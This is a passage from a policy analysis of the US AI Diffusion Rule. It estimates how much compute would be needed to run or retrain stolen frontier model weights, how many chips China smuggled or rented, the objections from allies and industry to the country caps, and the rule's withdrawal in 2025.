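The chip limit was a serious obstacle only for training runs much larger than DeepSeek's. With 1,700 chips, DeepSeek could have done all the training for V3 and R1 in a little over ten weeks. A single company with DeepSeek's skill could therefore have used the low-volume exception to train a model like R1 without stealing any weights.

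A thief might also want to train a stolen model further, perhaps to remove its refusals or specialise it. R1's further training used 5% as much computation as its original training. At that ratio, further training a model trained with 10^26 operations would take twelve weeks on 1,700 H100s or three days on 50,000.

### Running a stolen copy

Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token could process 50 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations. A thief would need only enough computing power for the tokens the stolen model processes.

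Running a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes at least 13 H100s, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. Together they have 280 gigabytes of memory left for the text the model is working on.

Sixteen H100s would cost $400,000 at about $25,000 each, not counting the rest of the server. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $768 a day. Sixteen chips are less than 1% of what one small buyer could import each year under the low-volume exception, and far below the 200 or so at which an exporter had to notify BIS in advance.

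By this measure, 1,700 H100s could hold 106 copies of the model and 50,000 could hold 3,125. Each copy can answer many people at once, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work the chips could do.

### A check against a real service

DeepSeek's *Day 6* describes how the company ran V3 and R1 for the public over 24 hours in late February 2025. DeepSeek handled every request from its website, app and API with an average of 1,814 H800s and a peak of 2,224. The chips processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The system reused stored results from earlier requests for 56% of the input tokens, which saved a lot of computing.

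DeepSeek gives separate speeds for servers that process prompts and servers that generate answers. At those speeds, the day's work would need about 95 servers for prompts and 131 for answers. The total matches the average of 227 eight-chip servers that the company reported.

DeepSeek generated each answer at 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 answers must have been in progress at any moment, or 51 per chip. It was running only about 31 copies of its models. It spread each copy over 32 chips for reading or 144 for writing, because large groups of chips use their computing power more efficiently.

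A fleet barely larger than one small buyer's yearly limit was therefore enough for a major public chatbot. Here is what the same output per chip would mean for other fleets:

| | 16 H100s | 1,700 H100s | 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train with 10^26 operations | 495 years | 4.7 years | 58 days |
| Copies of a trillion-weight model, by memory | 1 | 106 | 3,125 |
| Answers in progress at once | Up to 800 | 87,000 | 2.6 million |
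| Tokens written per day | Up to 1.5 billion | 157 billion | 4.6 trillion |

The last two rows are for a model like V3, which uses only 37 billion weights per token. A model that used three times as many would generate roughly a third as many tokens. The figures for 16 chips are upper limits, because so few chips couldn't match DeepSeek's efficiency. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, 16 chips would generate about 150 million tokens a day.

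The figure of 2.6 million is also consistent with an outside estimate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. So a country with enough chips to train a frontier model could immediately run a stolen one on a large scale.

### Models that think for longer

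Models in 2026 are larger than V3 and use many more tokens per task. DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion weights (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*). At one byte per weight, it would need three H100 servers instead of V3's two. The extra server makes little difference to a thief who could afford two.

The number of tokens matters more. A short chatbot answer might take 1,000 tokens, while an agent that spends hours writing software or looking for security flaws might go through 10 million. At DeepSeek's rate, this is what each fleet could do in a day:

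| | 1,700 H100s | 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 1,000 tokens | 157 million | 4.6 billion |
| Agent tasks of 10 million tokens | 15,700 | 463,000 |

Ord argues that this shift makes stolen weights less valuable. If a model needs 100 times as much computing power for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Running the model as widely as the leading companies do could cost far more than training it did.

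This part of Ord's argument assumes that training has stopped growing and that developers improve their models mainly by running them for longer on each problem. Epoch AI's figures from May 2025 showed the largest training runs still growing several-fold a year. Ord also notes that many methods for using extra computing power stop helping at some point, and that researchers have to work hard to get past that limit. Building a model that can make good use of 10 million tokens takes that work, so its weights are worth more to a thief than those of a model that can't.

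Longer thinking also helps people without frontier weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that, within limits, a smaller model can match a larger one if it gets more computing power when it runs. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that increasing running compute tenfold is worth about as much as increasing training compute fivefold (10^0.7). By that rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations would need about 27 times as much computing power per task to match one trained with 10^26. A small buyer could do this for a few important tasks, but not for millions of users.

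The rule could not address this because its threshold for models counted only training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the same gap in the thresholds of the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order.

### Harm that takes only a few copies

Some of the worst uses BIS was concerned about need very little computing power. A group seeking help with a pathogen could run a stolen model on 16 chips and generate a few thousand pages in minutes. Any limit on chip quantity high enough to supply a university laboratory would also have allowed this.

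Many common crimes don't need a stolen model. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), the RAND researcher Puri estimated the computing power behind disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Puri broke real cases into steps, such as writing a set of posts or generating a fake voice message, and measured what each step required on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. Ten V100s, which sell for a few thousand dollars on eBay, would have covered the upper estimate for every campaign.

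Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion weights and acknowledged that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out all of these campaigns well. But small models are improving quickly. Puri compared over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. The V100 was not under export control, and anyone could download the models, so neither the chip controls nor the weight controls in the AI Diffusion Rule applied to this kind of misuse.

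BIS could not easily have fixed this by lowering the limits, because a limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also have stopped ordinary work. Puri found that jobs such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems each took more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue more broadly in *The LLM Mirage* that security risks don't grow in proportion to the compute used to train frontier language models, since adversaries can get capabilities useful for weapons without that compute. This is a good argument against relying on chip counts alone, but a weaker one against protecting weights, because a frontier model might still help with tasks that small models can't do.

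### Use across a whole country

A defender of the chip limits could reply that the limits were mainly aimed at large-scale use of AI, not at misuse that needs only a few copies of a model. A government that wants AI throughout its economy, armed forces and police needs far more than 16 chips, and so does a company that wants to compete with OpenAI.

China's own use gives a sense of the scale. Officials there said the country processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025, 100 trillion by the end of that year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). DeepSeek's fleet handled 776 billion a day, counting both reading and writing, or about 430 million per chip. At that rate:

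| China's daily use | Tokens | H800s or H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 1 trillion | 2,300 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 234,000 |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 327,000 |

When BIS issued the rule, one country's allocation could have handled about 20 times as many tokens as all of China was using. By March 2026, matching China's use would have taken six or seven allocations. These numbers are rough, since other companies run models of other sizes and may use their chips less efficiently, but the change over 15 months is too large for those differences to matter much.

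So the reply was weak in January 2025 but much stronger a year later. Most capped countries are far smaller than China and would need fewer chips, but their use could grow just as fast. Before the end of 2027, a fixed allocation that looked generous at first could have become a real limit on running models.

Work by AI agents would have reached the limit sooner. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the tokens an AI system can process with those a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. It estimates that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI used roughly a tenth or a little more of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents (a measure that adds up different chips by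 computing power) at the end of 2025. At that ratio, 50,000 H100s would support a few hundred thousand digital workers. That could transform a spy agency or a large company, but it would add little to the workforce of a country like India.

Even with this reply, the limits fail as a defence against theft in capped countries. A government there could have hosted several hundred thousand H100s through validated companies, and any number of H20s, which did not count toward the cap. The validated companies would have had to follow BIS's security terms and could not have run a stolen model openly, but the H20s came with no such terms.

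### China and the older chip controls

Washington worried most about theft by China, where chip exports faced a presumption of denial instead of a cap. How much a Chinese company could do with stolen weights depended on the chips it had bought before the controls or legally since, Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's, and chips it could smuggle or rent.

Estimates of chip smuggling are large but uncertain. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

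The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations into chips that went missing outside China, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other starts from the number of dealers inside China and how much each sells. The combined median is 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power and 13 times the rule's allocation for a single country.

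| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates support each other less than they seem to, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took part of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. Epoch AI's other calculation assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling has become known, with a range of 10% to 80%. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 280,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One involves servers that employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted, and the other involves chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean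 cloud company.

Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

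Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their foreign subsidiaries. When Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it did not make clear whether such sales still needed a licence. It did not confirm that they did until it published guidance on 31 May 2026. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, suggests that American firms may have sold many chips to these subsidiaries while the requirement was unclear, but it gives no number.

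### Rented chips

Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them, and generally legal until the new rule of November 2026. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By total processing performance, those chips equal about 34,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in three months. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

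*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) puts the total between about 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper bound is the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025, minus those owned by companies in China or by firms that do not rent chips out, and those in data centres reserved for American AI laboratories. This counts every chip on the rental market, so China's share must be much smaller. The lower bound is the sum of deals reported in the press, and King thinks the real number is probably close to that. A simulation by ChinaTalk gave about 1 million.

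Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled and 1 million rented chips brings the total to nearly 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need for their work. The agreement is encouraging, but the ChinaTalk author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

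Chinese spies would risk detection if they ran stolen American weights on rented chips. In a Japanese data centre, for example, they would have to put the file on another company's computers, where the cloud company or a US-allied intelligence service might notice it. Using smuggled chips in China would avoid that risk. But rented chips could still help indirectly, because Chinese companies could move their ordinary work abroad and free up chips at home for the stolen model.

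China was short of chips overall, even with smuggling and renting. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article written after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, reported that the shortage was holding them back. It cited an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Such a shortage limits how widely China can use any model, whether stolen or home-grown.

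The rule would not have kept China from using a stolen model. A company that already serves millions of people can switch to a better model of similar size without changing its chips. If the stolen model needed twice as much computing power per answer, the company could serve about half as many people with it, or reserve it for research and military work. With roughly 2 million H100 equivalents in China, even 1% would be 20,000, or eleven times DeepSeek's fleet in February 2025.

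## Would the rule have cost the United States customers and allies?

The chip limits also applied to honest buyers, from Polish cloud companies to Indian laboratories, and most of the public argument about the rule concerned these buyers. Opponents thought they would turn to China and that friendly governments would resent the caps. Supporters replied that few buyers would ever reach the caps and that China had hardly any AI chips to spare. Production figures for 2025 support the claim about China. But the caps offended allies months before any company had to comply.

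The rule's docket holds 67 public comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). Some addressed issues other than chip sales. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American companies need users around the world because usage data helps improve their models. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that works on catastrophic risks from AI, discussed the role of a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development.

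### The argument that buyers would turn to China

Oracle, which sells cloud computing, attacked the rule before BIS had published it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the company, warned in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the plan would hand most of the world's advanced AI business to China. In a later post, *America Last* (2025), he argued that large economies would not forgo AI, so if they could not get enough American chips they would buy others. Chinese chips might be worse, he wrote, but buyers could compensate by using more of them. Their purchases would then fund better Chinese chips, and Beijing would no longer have to subsidise its chip makers directly. Glueck therefore wanted American companies to flood the world market and deprive their Chinese competitors of revenue.

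This argument does not require Chinese chips to be competitive at the start. It needs only enough frustrated buyers to finance the improvement.

Microsoft was more worried that the caps would weaken customers' confidence in future supply. A customer deciding where to build its business wants to know that it can buy more computing power in five years, so a cap can deter it long before the country reaches the limit. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* reported that customers in capped countries already had such worries, and compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. Microsoft supported the rule's security standards for data centres and its restrictions on how customers could use AI, but asked the government to drop the caps.

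The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for over 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, thought the caps would also distort competition. It expected companies to apply for licences early and ask for too many chips, partly to keep competitors out, and warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation. BIS's safeguards against hoarding would not have stopped a large company with a genuine order from doing this.

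In April 2025, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They predicted that other countries would buy "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

Some of the industry's claims were exaggerated. Nvidia complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. Heim replied in a ChinaTalk panel discussion, *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, that the new limits for capped countries applied only to data-centre chips, so they would not affect gamers in Saudi Arabia or India.

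Glueck (2025) claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80%. That figure fits the number of countries better than the value of sales. Glueck later counted about 143 of 185 countries, or 77%, in the second group. But the largest AI data centres were mostly in the United States, where the caps did not apply, and capped countries could still buy chips.

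### Friendly countries in the second group

On the day BIS issued the rule, two members of the European Commission objected. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the European Union as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Ten of the EU's 27 members were listed allies, 16 faced the cap, and Cyprus was in the arms-embargoed group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the 17 that were not listed allies and reports that members of the parliament saw the division as a serious problem for the EU's single market.

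DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association representing more than 45,000 businesses, asked the United States to treat the EU as a single member of the top group. Its argument was strongest for companies that wanted to own chips, because a Polish cloud company could not use the allied exception even for a data centre in Germany, while a German competitor could buy chips without a cap.

The rule divided the market for rented computing power much less. The Polish company could still rent chips in Paris to run models, or to train any model that took fewer than 10^26 operations. Few European companies needed more than that in 2025. Dividing the market for the chips themselves would also have been hard to enforce, since goods cross most borders inside the EU without customs checks.

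Poland's place in the second tier was also awkward because Poland is a NATO member and the Trump administration was pressing Europe to buy more American goods. In February 2025, Microsoft's president announced a $700 million data-centre expansion in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and reported that Polish leaders were asking why their country was in the second tier. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted "more than twenty" NATO allies in that tier. The correct number is 19 of NATO's 32 members, still a majority.

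Glueck pointed out that the rule put Israel in the same group as Yemen. A leaked earlier draft had listed 20 favoured countries, and Glueck's account suggests that Switzerland and Poland were the two later removed. The ranking annoyed Poland and Israel, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. BIS had published general criteria, but even Heim, who defended much of the rule, could not say how BIS had chosen the second group.

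The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested using the export regulations' existing country groups, two of which list low-risk countries. This would have saved companies from learning a new list and BIS from defending it.

The rule made some chip purchases easier for Gulf companies, whereas Polish, Swiss and Indian companies faced a cap where there had been none. Since October 2023, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed a licence for each shipment of advanced chips, and American officials negotiated the conditions in private. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had been closely involved in the terms for G42, an Emirati AI company working with Microsoft. Egan argued on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that officials could not handle every such deal individually. Under the new rule, Gulf companies knew in advance what they would have to do, and validated status would have spared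 them the separate licences.

### The complaint about complexity

A universal validated end user could put up to 25% of its computing power in capped countries combined, and up to 7% in any one of them. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that 143 countries had in effect become three and a half, leaving most with no chips from these companies. This is true only if a company fills each country to the limit before moving on to the next. A company with 2 million H100s could instead put 1% of them, or 20,000, in each of 25 countries.

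Glueck had a better objection to the use of percentages. A company that installed more AI chips in the United States, even for gaming, could install more abroad, although building a data centre in Ohio would not make its data centre in Malaysia any safer.

Oracle also found a problem in the security terms. According to Glueck, one of the controls in FedRAMP High, the US government's cloud security standard, requires data centres to be on US territory or elsewhere under US jurisdiction. No foreign data centre therefore met the standard. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, because the purpose of universal status was to let companies build abroad. But BIS would have had to waive the control or clarify what it meant before January 2026, when the security terms were due to apply.

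The Semiconductor Industry Association listed smaller defects:

- The manufacturing exception covered making and storing chips but not repairing them.
- Replacing a broken chip with an identical one could use up part of a country's allocation.
- The low-volume exception gave "ultimate consignee" a different meaning from the one in the rest of the export regulations.
- The same exception excluded sales through distributors, even when the manufacturer knew the final customer.

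The association also worried about a separate BIS rule, issued days later, that presumed many advanced wafers and unpackaged chips to be AI chips. Wafers and unpackaged chips cross several borders during production. In the association's example, silicon with 0.9 million TPP of computing power would count as 2.7 million because three countries would each record it. The manufacturing exception seems to solve much of this problem, since shipments under it did not count toward the allocation. But in some cases a factory would not have known a chip's TPP, because the second rule barred it from relying on figures from chip designers BIS had not approved.

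BIS could have fixed most of these defects without giving up the caps. The bigger practical concern was that it might not have enough staff to run the system. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that it did. Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed about the caps, but both asked for the agency to get more resources.

### The case for the rule

Raimondo defended the rule as a way to manage security risks while allowing for "the desire of our allies to share in the benefits" of AI, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Supporters argued that the caps would not affect most customers, and that the few they did affect had good reasons to accept American terms.

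The first part depended on the low-volume exception, which the White House expected to cover the overwhelming majority of orders. The published rule gave each buyer its own limit of about 1,700 H100s a year, nearly enough to run DeepSeek's public service. Glueck had dismissed the exception as "essentially a null set", but was writing about a draft and described its limits as caps for whole countries.

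The White House was probably right about the number of orders, but that number doesn't show how many chips the exception would have covered. If 99 universities and companies each ordered 50 chips and one cloud company ordered 20,000, the exception would cover 99% of the orders but only about 20% of the chips. Because the limit was set in TPP, it would also have allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. Some members of the Semiconductor Industry Association had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years, and a buyer of chips four times as powerful as the H100 could have imported only about 425 under the exception.

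Supporters also valued the caps as a way to bargain for better security and tighter export controls from those who wanted more chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argued that the scheme for validated companies gave firms in capped countries a reason to disentangle themselves from Chinese technology. Rhodium Group, though critical of the ratios and caps, agreed that the rule gave BIS significant leverage over data-centre companies.

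Among AI developers, Anthropic made the most detailed case for the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called it essential to competition with China and asked the government to strengthen it. Anthropic proposed three changes:

1. Countries with good security could move up a tier or get more chips by signing agreements with Washington. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
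2. The government would lower the limit of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it.
3. BIS would get more money for enforcement.

Anthropic also feared that AI data centres would move abroad as other industries had. It noted that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that Chinese firms controlled over 90% of the solar-panel industry, which began in the United States. The comparison is loose because Chinese companies own those solar factories, whereas American companies would have owned many of the foreign data centres.

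Some of Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was also weak. It cited a woman who hid processors under a fake pregnancy bump, but they were about 200 ordinary Intel PC chips. It also cited 53,000 banned chips that reached China through South Korea, but these were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, so they were not top AI chips. A Singaporean case involving $390 million of servers was much more relevant.

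Companies on both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia wanted to sell chips everywhere, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, told ChinaTalk that the largest cloud companies might benefit from the rule, because they had the lawyers and security certificates to get universal status and small competitors did not. The Semiconductor Industry Association criticized the rule for the same reason, warning of a "global oligopoly". Microsoft and Oracle opposed the caps even though they stood to gain from this advantage, which makes their objections somewhat more credible.

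### How many planned data centres exceeded the caps?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Microsoft and Oracle did not name any project that the rule would have stopped. Heim told ChinaTalk that better data were needed on how many chips each country was buying and whether the buyers were local companies or American cloud firms.

The rough estimates below are based on a few public figures. They assume that all the money in a project is spent on H100s at $25,000 each, and that each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts. They are upper limits, because data centres also need land, buildings and ordinary computers.

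| Plan | Size | H100s at most | Share of one country's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's expansion in Poland | $700 million | 28,000 | 56% |
| Oracle's investment in Malaysia | $6.5 billion | 260,000 | 5 times |
| All data centres added in Malaysia in recent years | 3 gigawatts | 2.1 million | 43 times |

Microsoft's own example would have fitted within Poland's allocation. If Microsoft had obtained universal status, the example would not have counted toward that allocation. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. If its spending was proportional to its computing power, the 7% limit would have allowed it to spend $5.6 billion in Poland, eight times what it had announced.

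Malaysia is the opposite case. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the source of the 3-gigawatt figure, told ChinaTalk that this was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Even if only a tenth of it was for AI chips, Malaysia would have needed four allocations. But Patel added that ByteDance and other Chinese companies were behind much of this construction, which was one of the main reasons for the rule.

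The caps would have made little difference in most capped countries but a large difference in a few, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, where big projects would have had to go through validated companies. Goodrich expected companies with real demand to get their approvals. He was less sure about governments planning to spend $5 billion to $10 billion on national AI data centres, though he considered some of these centres questionable investments anyway.

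Whether Nvidia would have lost sales depends on what was in short supply. If there were not enough chips to go round, as Anthropic argued, a chip that could not go to Malaysia would have gone to another buyer. Patel thought data centres with enough electricity were scarcer than chips. If so, some chips would have had no other buyer, and Nvidia would have sold fewer. ChinaTalk's panel suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, since firms had called earlier controls catastrophic in public and then reported no serious effect. When the panel met, just after the rule came out, no company had warned its shareholders of losses.

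### Could Chinese chips have filled the gap?

Heim said in January 2025 that a colleague had looked for data centres outside China that used Chinese AI chips and had not found many. Heim found only two models trained on Huawei's Ascend chips among the 250 with known hardware in an Epoch AI database of about 800 models. Buyers could freely buy from Nvidia at the time, so these findings don't establish what they would have done under a cap.

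Huawei's chips were improving. Heim estimated that the Ascend 910B, Huawei's best chip on the market, was at least four years behind Nvidia's best. Anthropic's comment three months later gave figures for the newer 910C, which performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is a TPP of about 12,500, or 79% of an H100's. The 910C was only about 31% as fast as Nvidia's latest chip, the GB200, and did half as much computing per watt. Its software was also worse, and DeepSeek reportedly thought the software would take years to catch up. Still, a buyer with cheap power and no access to Nvidia chips could have done useful work with the 910C.

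The number of chips China could make was the greater obstacle. Lutnick estimated that Huawei would make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*. If all were 910Cs, they would equal about 158,000 H100s, just over three countries' allocations. There were about 143 capped countries to supply, and China's own companies wanted the chips too. Those companies had legally imported around a million weaker Nvidia chips in 2024, five times Huawei's expected output for 2025.

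Even after a capped country had used up its allocation, buyers there who mainly wanted to run chatbots could have ordered Nvidia's H20 chips, which the rule did not cap, before considering Huawei.

Opponents had a better case for the years after 2025. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, still describes Huawei's output as a fraction of what the United States and its partners make. But Chinese factories have learned to make near-frontier chips on older machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light. Fedasiuk and Torres think China will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

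Two million working dies would make a million 910Cs, equal to about 790,000 H100s or 16 country allocations. That would be five times Huawei's expected output for 2025. But a printed die may not work. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, and each chip also needs advanced memory, which the United States restricted in late 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter controls on chip-making machines, so they have some reason to stress what China could achieve.

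Even a million chips would probably have stayed mostly in China. Its AI companies were still short of computing power in 2026, and AEI thinks the shortage prevents them from serving their models to users around the world. Exporting chips in bulk would have made the shortage worse. Beijing could have sent some abroad anyway to win a few important customers, but it could not have supplied most of the capped countries by the end of 2027.

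Buyers could have turned to China without buying Chinese chips, though. Oracle feared they would adopt Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and rent computing power from Chinese cloud companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that Alibaba was already expanding its cloud business abroad and that Huawei had opened a data centre in Egypt. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on American chips, so China's chip production doesn't limit how far they can spread. But a cap on chips would have given buyers little extra reason to choose them, because a shortage of computing power would have restricted the use of American and Chinese models alike.

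Egan thought the greater danger lay outside AI, where governments that no longer trusted American technology could more easily switch suppliers. The supply chain for advanced chips is so narrow that few countries could replace it, however annoyed they were. She compared it to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had talked for eight or nine years about depending less on China without changing much.

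### What later events can show

Commerce never enforced the caps, so no country used up its allocation and had to choose between waiting and buying from Huawei. If Huawei exported few chips in 2025 and 2026, one obvious reason is that most of its potential customers could still buy from Nvidia.

Other policies changed too. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, it warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips could bring criminal penalties, according to Jenner & Block. That warning alone might have deterred buyers from choosing Huawei. The United States had restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. In January 2026, it began allowing sales of the much stronger H200 there in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes. The new agreements with Gulf states also changed the market.

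By mid-May 2026, Nvidia had not sold a single H200 chip to a Chinese company because Beijing objected, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. CNAS considered the H200 a significant step up from anything China could get at home. Beijing was probably trying to protect its chip industry, since it turned down better foreign chips while Chinese companies were short of computing power. China was therefore pursuing self-sufficiency with or without the AI Diffusion Rule, which weakens the claim that the rule would have caused it. Export revenue from capped countries could still have sped it up.

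Production figures are the most useful later evidence, because factories take years to build and the rule had little time to affect output. They support the view that China could not have replaced American chips in 2025, but they cannot show whether four or five years of caps would have created a serious competitor, which was Oracle's main fear.

The effect on allies is easier to judge because it did not depend on enforcement. European officials protested on the first day, and Microsoft's customers were worried within weeks. The rule therefore did some harm, though none of the companies reported a cancelled order.

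### A worldwide rule in the last week of a presidency

John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the government had rushed the rule out "days before a presidential transition" without meaningful input from industry, as Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs* reports. Nvidia accused officials of drafting it in secret. Glueck asked BIS to withdraw it and publish a proposal for comment instead, arguing that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days.

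BIS probably broke no law by skipping that step, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to propose a rule first. Companies also had some warning. BIS had asked them in October 2023 for ideas on preventing diversion, and Goodrich recalled that their response was lukewarm. By December 2024, companies knew enough about the plan to lobby against it. That month, CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and communications companies, and four other associations wrote to the administration to complain about the rule's reported content and the rush. The published rule gave companies 120 days to comply, up from 60 in the leaked draft.

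But companies had to respond to leaks, without knowing whether officials would read their objections. An ordinary comment period tends to catch mistakes like those over repairs, definitions and FedRAMP. BIS took comments after issuing the rule, but they were due on the day companies had to start complying, so the Semiconductor Industry Association submitted its comments a month early to give the government time to make changes.

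The usual argument against publishing a proposal first is that buyers could stockpile chips before the rule takes effect. Anthropic reported that Chinese firms were already stockpiling before the May deadline, and urged the government not to pause the rule while revising it. It noted that they had ordered $16 billion of H20s before the United States restricted that chip. This is a good argument against delay, but BIS had already given buyers four months, so a 90-day comment period would have extended the opportunity to stockpile rather than created it.

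Egan offered a more political explanation for the timing, which was that officials had worked on the rule for months and did not want that work wasted. She thought the timing might even suit the next administration, which could negotiate from a strict starting point without taking the blame for it. Companies would have to propose something better instead of just objecting. Several did, and Microsoft's proposal to keep the security terms and drop the caps was a workable compromise. The timing also meant that the people who wrote the rule would not be in office to defend or repair it.

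The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the problem of chip smuggling to return. Smuggling had moved to Southeast Asia after the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia, and new controls in Southeast Asia might push it to India or Latin America. If officials tired of responding country by country, they might revive the rule's three groups of countries in a simpler and stronger form.

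## How was the rule withdrawn, and what was its legal status until November 2026?

The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to repeal it, but the repeal took eighteen months. By mid-2026, officials disagreed about whether the decision not to enforce the rule had let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips through foreign subsidiaries.

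### The announcement of May 2025

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons for withdrawing the rule. The department said that the new requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Companies and European officials had already made both objections.

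Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to formalise the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement "in the future". It gave no timetable and did not say what the replacement would contain, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) pointed out. The press release did not mention model weights.

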